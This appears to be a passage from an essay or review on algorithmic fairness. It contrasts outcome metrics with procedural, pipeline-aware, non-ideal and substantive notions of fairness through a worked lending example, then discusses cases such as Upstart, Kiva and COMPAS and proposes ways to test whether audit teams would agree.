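### Comparing projects with and without a fairness duty

The best-known individual cases mostly support the view that attention to fairness does not displace the other questions. A comparison of Black and white patients led Optum to work on a different prediction target for its algorithm. Measured gaps in facial recognition accuracy between demographic groups gave campaigners an argument for banning the technology. In Amsterdam, the official who ended the Smart Check welfare system cited its bias.

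Amsterdam also supports the critics' case, because the hope of building a fair model helped keep the project going for more than a year after the Participation Council had asked the city to stop. Relying on famous cases of any kind is also a problem, because journalists have little to write about when a team equalizes a metric and never asks another question.

A better study would follow many similar projects, only some of which are legally required to test for fairness. Researchers would record each project's goal and target variable at the start, and later count how many teams had changed the target, given affected people a real decision to make, or dropped the system. These outcomes should be less common under the legal requirement if fairness work displaces other questions, and more common if it leads teams to ask them.

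The study would also have to record people's reasons. An employer in New York might drop a hiring tool just to avoid paying for an audit, or keep the tool but give its score slightly less weight so that the law no longer applies. Neither would mean that anyone had thought harder about the tool's purpose. The study would need to track staff time too. The displacement argument depends on a team having a fixed amount of attention, but regulated American lenders set up whole teams to prevent discrimination. A lender that hires such a team gains people who could question its target, even if they spend most of their week on metrics.

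New York would be a reasonable place to start. WilmerHale is advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the city investigates them. If the city collected those inventories now, with a note of what each tool predicts and why the employer chose it, researchers could see in a few years which tools had changed.

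## Can a wider idea of fairness cover process and structure

If fairness included how an institution makes a decision and the conditions surrounding it, a team told to build a fair system would have to ask the critics' questions as part of the job. Several scholars have tried to widen the idea this way, while others would keep fairness as a comparison of outcomes between groups and use other concepts alongside it. The wider versions reveal problems that metrics miss. But different versions lead to different advice about the same system, and nobody has shown that separate teams using the same version would agree.

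Many engineers already define fairness more broadly than they measure it. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) examined 45 literature reviews from software engineering. All 45 define fairness as the absence of discrimination in outcomes, and 19 also require the process to be impartial, consistent and respectful. But the metrics in those reviews mostly compare outcomes.

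### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. People in group B have shorter credit histories, and some have none.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 63 | 36 |
| Would repay, refused | 17 | 24 |
| Would default, approved | 7 | 4 |
| Would default, refused | 13 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

In both groups, 90 percent of approved borrowers repay. But the lender approves 79 percent of the people in group A who would repay and only 60 percent of those in group B. The lender is therefore fair by some standard metrics and unfair by others, and none of them shows why group B's histories are shorter.

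### Procedural fairness

Procedural fairness is about how an institution reaches a decision, whatever the result. People accept unfavorable decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes this finding as replicated across legal, medical and economic settings. The philosopher John Rawls went further with "pure" procedural justice, in which a result is just because a just process produced it, as with a fair lottery. Lending fits that idea poorly because its results can be judged separately from the process, by whether the applicant would repay. The lender could apply the same careful rules to everyone and still refuse the 24 people in group B who would have repaid.

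One way to measure procedural fairness is to ask people which facts a model may use. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes three versions of the question, from work by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. People can say whether a fact is fair to use without knowing its effects, whether it is fair if it makes the model more accurate, or whether it is fair even if it widens a gap between groups. If U is everyone surveyed and U(s) is the set of people who accept fact s, a model that uses n facts scores

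|U(1) ∩ U(2) ∩ … ∩ U(n)| / |U|

which is the share of people who accept all of them. If 90 of 100 people accept the use of missed payments, 70 accept length of credit history, and 65 accept both, a model that uses both scores 0.65. The lender could raise its score to 0.90 by dropping length of history. *Algorithmic Fairness* warns that such surveys can bring in hidden prejudice. If most of the people surveyed had long credit histories, they might see nothing wrong with rewarding them.

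Other methods look at how the model reaches its scores. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a metric based on explanations, which here means estimates of how much each input added to a person's score. In a 2026 thesis, Ferrara describes a related test, the Equal Treatment Inspector. This is a second program that sees only the explanations and tries to guess which group each person belongs to. If it does better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently, even if it approves both at the same rate. The lender's model might work like this:

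| Average effect on the score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | +10 | −10 |
| Record of paying rent | −10 | +10 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 |

The average scores are equal, but the inspector could easily tell the groups apart.

This test is very hard to pass when groups already differ. A lender that gave everyone the same points for each year of credit history would still fail, because group B has fewer years. Ferrara intends this, since equal treatment in the thesis rules out both direct and indirect dependence on group membership. To pass, the lender would probably have to stop using credit history, even if it predicts repayment well.

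Carey and Wu report an objection by Xiang and Raji, who think machine learning researchers have narrowed the legal idea of a fair procedure to the workings of the algorithm. Xiang and Raji want researchers to study the system around the algorithm and how people use it. On this broader view, an applicant who has no credit record and is refused might need a reason for the refusal, a chance to show that she has paid her rent for ten years, and someone with the authority to change the decision.

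### Pipeline-aware fairness

A pipeline is the series of stages through which a team builds a system, from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it in use. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) argue that a team that finds a fairness gap should trace it back through these stages, change the choice that caused it, and test again.

The lender might find that its developers had deleted past borrowers' incomplete records from the training data, so the model learned little about how people without a credit history repay. Black and colleagues cite experiments in which deleting incomplete records, instead of filling in the gaps, noticeably changed how a model treated different groups. They found no tool that helps a team foresee such effects.

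One search for a fairer lending model looked at only one stage of the pipeline. In 2020 the lending company Upstart, the civil rights group NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to investigate whether Upstart's model discriminated by race. The NAACP was worried about inputs such as the name of an applicant's college. The investigators found a legally relevant gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. They avoided the usual fairness techniques, apparently because using race to adjust a model could itself be illegal, and instead tried many combinations of inputs. They found a less discriminatory model, with some loss of performance, but the work took so long that Upstart had updated its own model before they finished. Black and colleagues think a search across the whole pipeline might have found a better model sooner, which is plausible but untested.

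Tracing a harm to its cause is also hard. Black and colleagues report a classroom exercise with 37 students who had all taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, small groups had 30 minutes to analyze a system. The finance group said its task was to assess "creditworthiness" but didn't say how to measure it, and suggested developers' biases as the source of unequal lending. Several groups blamed biased data and proposed collecting more. An experienced team with a real system and more time should do better, though the researchers say they have seen similar difficulties among practitioners.

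### The non-ideal approach

A team that traces the gap to short credit histories still has to decide who should address them. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, approach this question through the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory in political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a just world and judge the real one by how far it falls short. Most fairness researchers do the same on a small scale when they assume that fair decisions would be equal in some respect and adjust a model until its decisions are. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual complaint and ask what caused the problem, who should correct it, and what a proposed remedy would do.

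Closing a gap without asking these questions can hurt the people it should help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with real data on admissions to a graduate program in computer science. The algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without access to their gender, so it favored subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction. It penalized women as well as men who applied in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning. The lender could make the same mistake if it had to approve both groups at equal rates without knowing who belonged to which. Its model might favor applicants from neighborhoods where group B is common, which would not help members of group B who lived elsewhere.

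A lender taking a non-ideal approach would first find out why the credit histories are short. If it had turned group B away for years, it would have a strong duty to repair the damage. If other banks had turned them away, its duty would be less clear. If many people in group B had recently moved to the country, perhaps nobody had wronged them, and the lender could simply accept foreign credit records. Fazelpour and Lipton offer no rule for sorting such cases and say that human judgment is unavoidable.

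They also cover complaints that involve no comparison between groups. A judge who denies everyone parole without considering their cases treats all groups equally and still violates each person's rights.

### Substantive fairness

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) proposes the most ambitious expansion of fairness, distinguishing formal from substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard, using the facts at the moment of decision. Substantive equality aims to end social hierarchies, in which some groups treat others as inferior and arrange institutions to their own advantage.

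Green's best argument is that even a model that predicts perfectly can pass on the effects of past discrimination. In the lending example, a perfect model would approve 80 people in group A and 60 in group B, and it would satisfy both equalized odds and calibration. If fewer people in group B can repay because of past discrimination, the model would still deny them loans for that reason, and no metric based on errors would reveal the problem because the model makes no errors.

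Green proposes three steps:

1. Diagnose the inequality by asking whether gaps in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both is no, ordinary fairness methods are enough.
2. Look for reforms. A "relational" reform reduces the inequality before anyone makes the decision, and a "structural" reform reduces the harm to people who get an unfavorable one.
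3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with any of these reforms.

Green's examples of structural reform in the criminal courts include places that stopped seeking pre-trial detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. The lender could make a relational reform by offering small first loans that let people build a credit record. Stopping landlords and employers from using credit scores, so that a poor score did less damage, would be a structural reform, but it would require legislation.

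Green calls this an escape from the impossibility theorems. The theorems still hold, but the conflict they describe matters less when groups are more equal or a refusal does people less harm. Either change could take decades, and the lender has to decide whom to approve this year.

### Where the advice conflicts

Suppose the lender's staff propose to drop length of credit history from the model. Anyone using Ferrara's test would welcome this, because it removes an input that reveals group membership. A pipeline-aware team would want to test the change first, since it might make the model refuse more creditworthy people in both groups, and better handling of missing records might do more good. Fazelpour and Lipton would ask why the credit histories were short. Green would presumably consider dropping the input a minor change, because even a perfect model would refuse more people in group B.

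The lender could follow some of this advice at the same time, for example by explaining its refusals while it repairs its data. Other parts conflict with each other. Offering first loans specifically to members of group B would violate equal treatment in Ferrara's sense, because the offer would depend on group membership.

The word "structural" has more than one meaning. Ferrara uses it for any setting in which relationships among people or things shape the results, such as a social network or a ranking. A website that lists loan requests might assess every request accurately and still put group B's far down the list because that group's earlier requests got few clicks. A researcher can measure this difference in placement directly. Structural reform in Green's sense changes what depends on a decision, which requires politics as well as measurement.

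### Justice indicators at Kiva

Kiva is an American nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers in 79 countries. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, worked with nine of its employees to decide how to judge the software that recommends loans. They used organizational justice, a theory first developed to study how employees judge their employers' decisions. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, note that the part of the theory dealing with outcomes gets the most attention. The Kiva study gave as much space to process and to how the site treats people as it did to outcomes.

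| Part of organizational justice | What it asks at Kiva | Some proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Does the site foster respectful, clear connections? | Emotion conveyed by photographs; depth of information given to lenders |
| Procedural | Are the algorithms transparent, consistent and justifiable? | Share of users who search for loans themselves; users' opinions of the algorithms |
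| Distributive | Are outcomes equitable for everyone involved? | Risk to the lender compared with benefit to the borrower; feedback on fairness |

The staff raised problems that a comparison of funding rates would not explain. One thought that a clear photograph of a smiling face probably attracts lenders, which is unfair to borrowers without one. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. A third worried about how much Kiva should "play God" by telling lenders which loans deserve their money.

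The indicators are less useful for judging whether Kiva is fair. Kiva can count how many people search for loans themselves, but nobody has said whether 40 percent would be fairer than 60. When each workshop had to choose three key measures, the most popular were how well Kiva converts and keeps lenders, and how often loans that are nearly funded or about to expire get funded. Both measure results. Keeping lenders is also an ordinary business goal, though staff argued that returning lenders would eventually help more borrowers. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues mainly want the indicators to start discussions among staff, and have not yet built the dashboard that will display them.

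No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers relied on employees to speak for both, citing privacy rules and the difficulty of working with borrowers across many countries and languages. This is a serious gap in a study of respectful treatment, because the people in the photographs had no chance to say how they want Kiva to present them.

Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, propose that a system should count as fair only if it passes formal checks at every stage of the pipeline and also seems fair to the people it judges. The researchers suspect that people judge a system by their own, possibly mistaken, idea of how it works. Their early-stage project has no results yet.

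People can wrongly perceive a system as fair or unfair. A courteous letter with clear reasons might satisfy an applicant whom the lender wrongly refused, since she can't see how the lender treated anyone else. Another applicant might distrust a careful model because of how banks treated her parents. Lindermayr and colleagues recognize this problem and want systems to give people enough information to judge those systems well.

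### What auditors and courts could use

A concept of fairness that covers inputs, reasons, respect, causes and social hierarchy is hard to audit. New York's auditors can calculate an impact ratio, but they can't calculate whether refusing a loan worsens a social hierarchy. Green accepts that the questions in substantive fairness have no neutral answers, and observes that defenders of formal methods tend to answer "no" to both questions in the first step. Green proposes giving disadvantaged communities a significant voice in answering the questions. That may improve the answers, but a regulator would still find it hard to penalize a lender for reaching a different answer.

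Narrow metrics can be unreliable too, especially for small groups. Suppose the lender approves 4 of 10 applicants from a small minority and half of all other applicants. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.8, which meets the four-fifths rule, but one more refusal in the minority group would reduce it to 0.6. Ferrara proposes using statistical tests suited to the size of the group and identifying cases with too little data to detect unfairness. This makes a narrow audit more reliable without widening its scope.

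Some of the confusion comes from calling a metric "fairness". Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring platform Pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity. They partly blame researchers, who often present such metrics as definitions of fairness. One response is to demand more of anything called fair. Another is to give the metrics plainer names, so that a company could claim only "similar selection rates". Lawmakers could then write separate duties to explain decisions, hear appeals and justify the choice of target. The second approach seems better for enforcement, because a court could apply each duty without settling what fairness means.

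*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) also proposes a second concept alongside fairness, recognition, to address problems with how AI represents people. It credits outcome metrics with making harms in areas such as hiring and lending measurable, but finds that the focus on these metrics led researchers to neglect problems of representation.

A deeper objection is that fairness research inherited its habits from American anti-discrimination law, and would keep them under a wider definition of fairness. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, describes three of these habits. Courts look for an individual wrongdoer, and engineers look for bad data or a bad algorithm, so both overlook causes that nobody can trace to one source. Courts have also tended to consider one trait at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw found that Black women lost employment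 cases partly because courts compared them with Black men or white women, both of whom had an advantage they lacked. Finally, the law concentrates on a limited set of goods, such as rights, opportunities and money. Hoffmann concludes that fairness work fails to challenge the hierarchy that advantages some people and disadvantages others.

This criticism applies to pipeline-aware fairness, which still looks for a faulty part to repair. Green, who cites Hoffmann, avoids the problem with substantive fairness, which starts from the hierarchy. But looking for a specific fault also makes the law workable, because a court can order a lender to change a rule but not to end a hierarchy.

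### Testing whether teams would agree

In a direct test, several independent teams would receive the same files on a set of lending systems and recommend whether and how each lender should change its system. Some teams would use one of the wider notions of fairness, and others only standard metrics. The teams using metrics would calculate the same numbers but might disagree about which ones matter, as happened in the COMPAS dispute. A fair comparison would therefore look at all the teams' recommendations.

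Raw agreement would be misleading, because critics using a wide notion may find fault with almost any system in an unequal society. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of cases on which two teams agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two teams judge 40 systems and agree on 30, so p is 0.75. If each team calls half the systems unfair, e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.5. If each calls 80 percent unfair, e is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, and kappa is only about 0.22.

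The teams should also record how they reached each verdict. *ACROCPoLis* (Aler Tubella, Coelho Mollo and colleagues, 2023) provides seven headings for this: actors, context, resources, outcome, criteria, power, and the links among them. The framework describes a dispute without judging who is right. Applied to COMPAS, it suggests that ProPublica and Northpointe had the same actors in mind but stressed different parts of the context. ProPublica emphasized the effect of racism on arrests and convictions, and Northpointe the courts' limited resources. Records like these would help separate disagreements about facts, which more research might resolve, from disagreements about values.

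The teams should include borrowers and people with different politics, because members who already shared Green's view of social hierarchy could agree with one another and persuade nobody else. Since teams could still agree on a bad recommendation, lenders would also have to try the most common ones and track what happened to applicants, including how many won appeals and how many later built a credit record. If teams using a wider idea of fairness repeatedly recommended the same changes, and those changes helped applicants more than adjusting a metric did, regulators would have good reason to write that idea into their rules.
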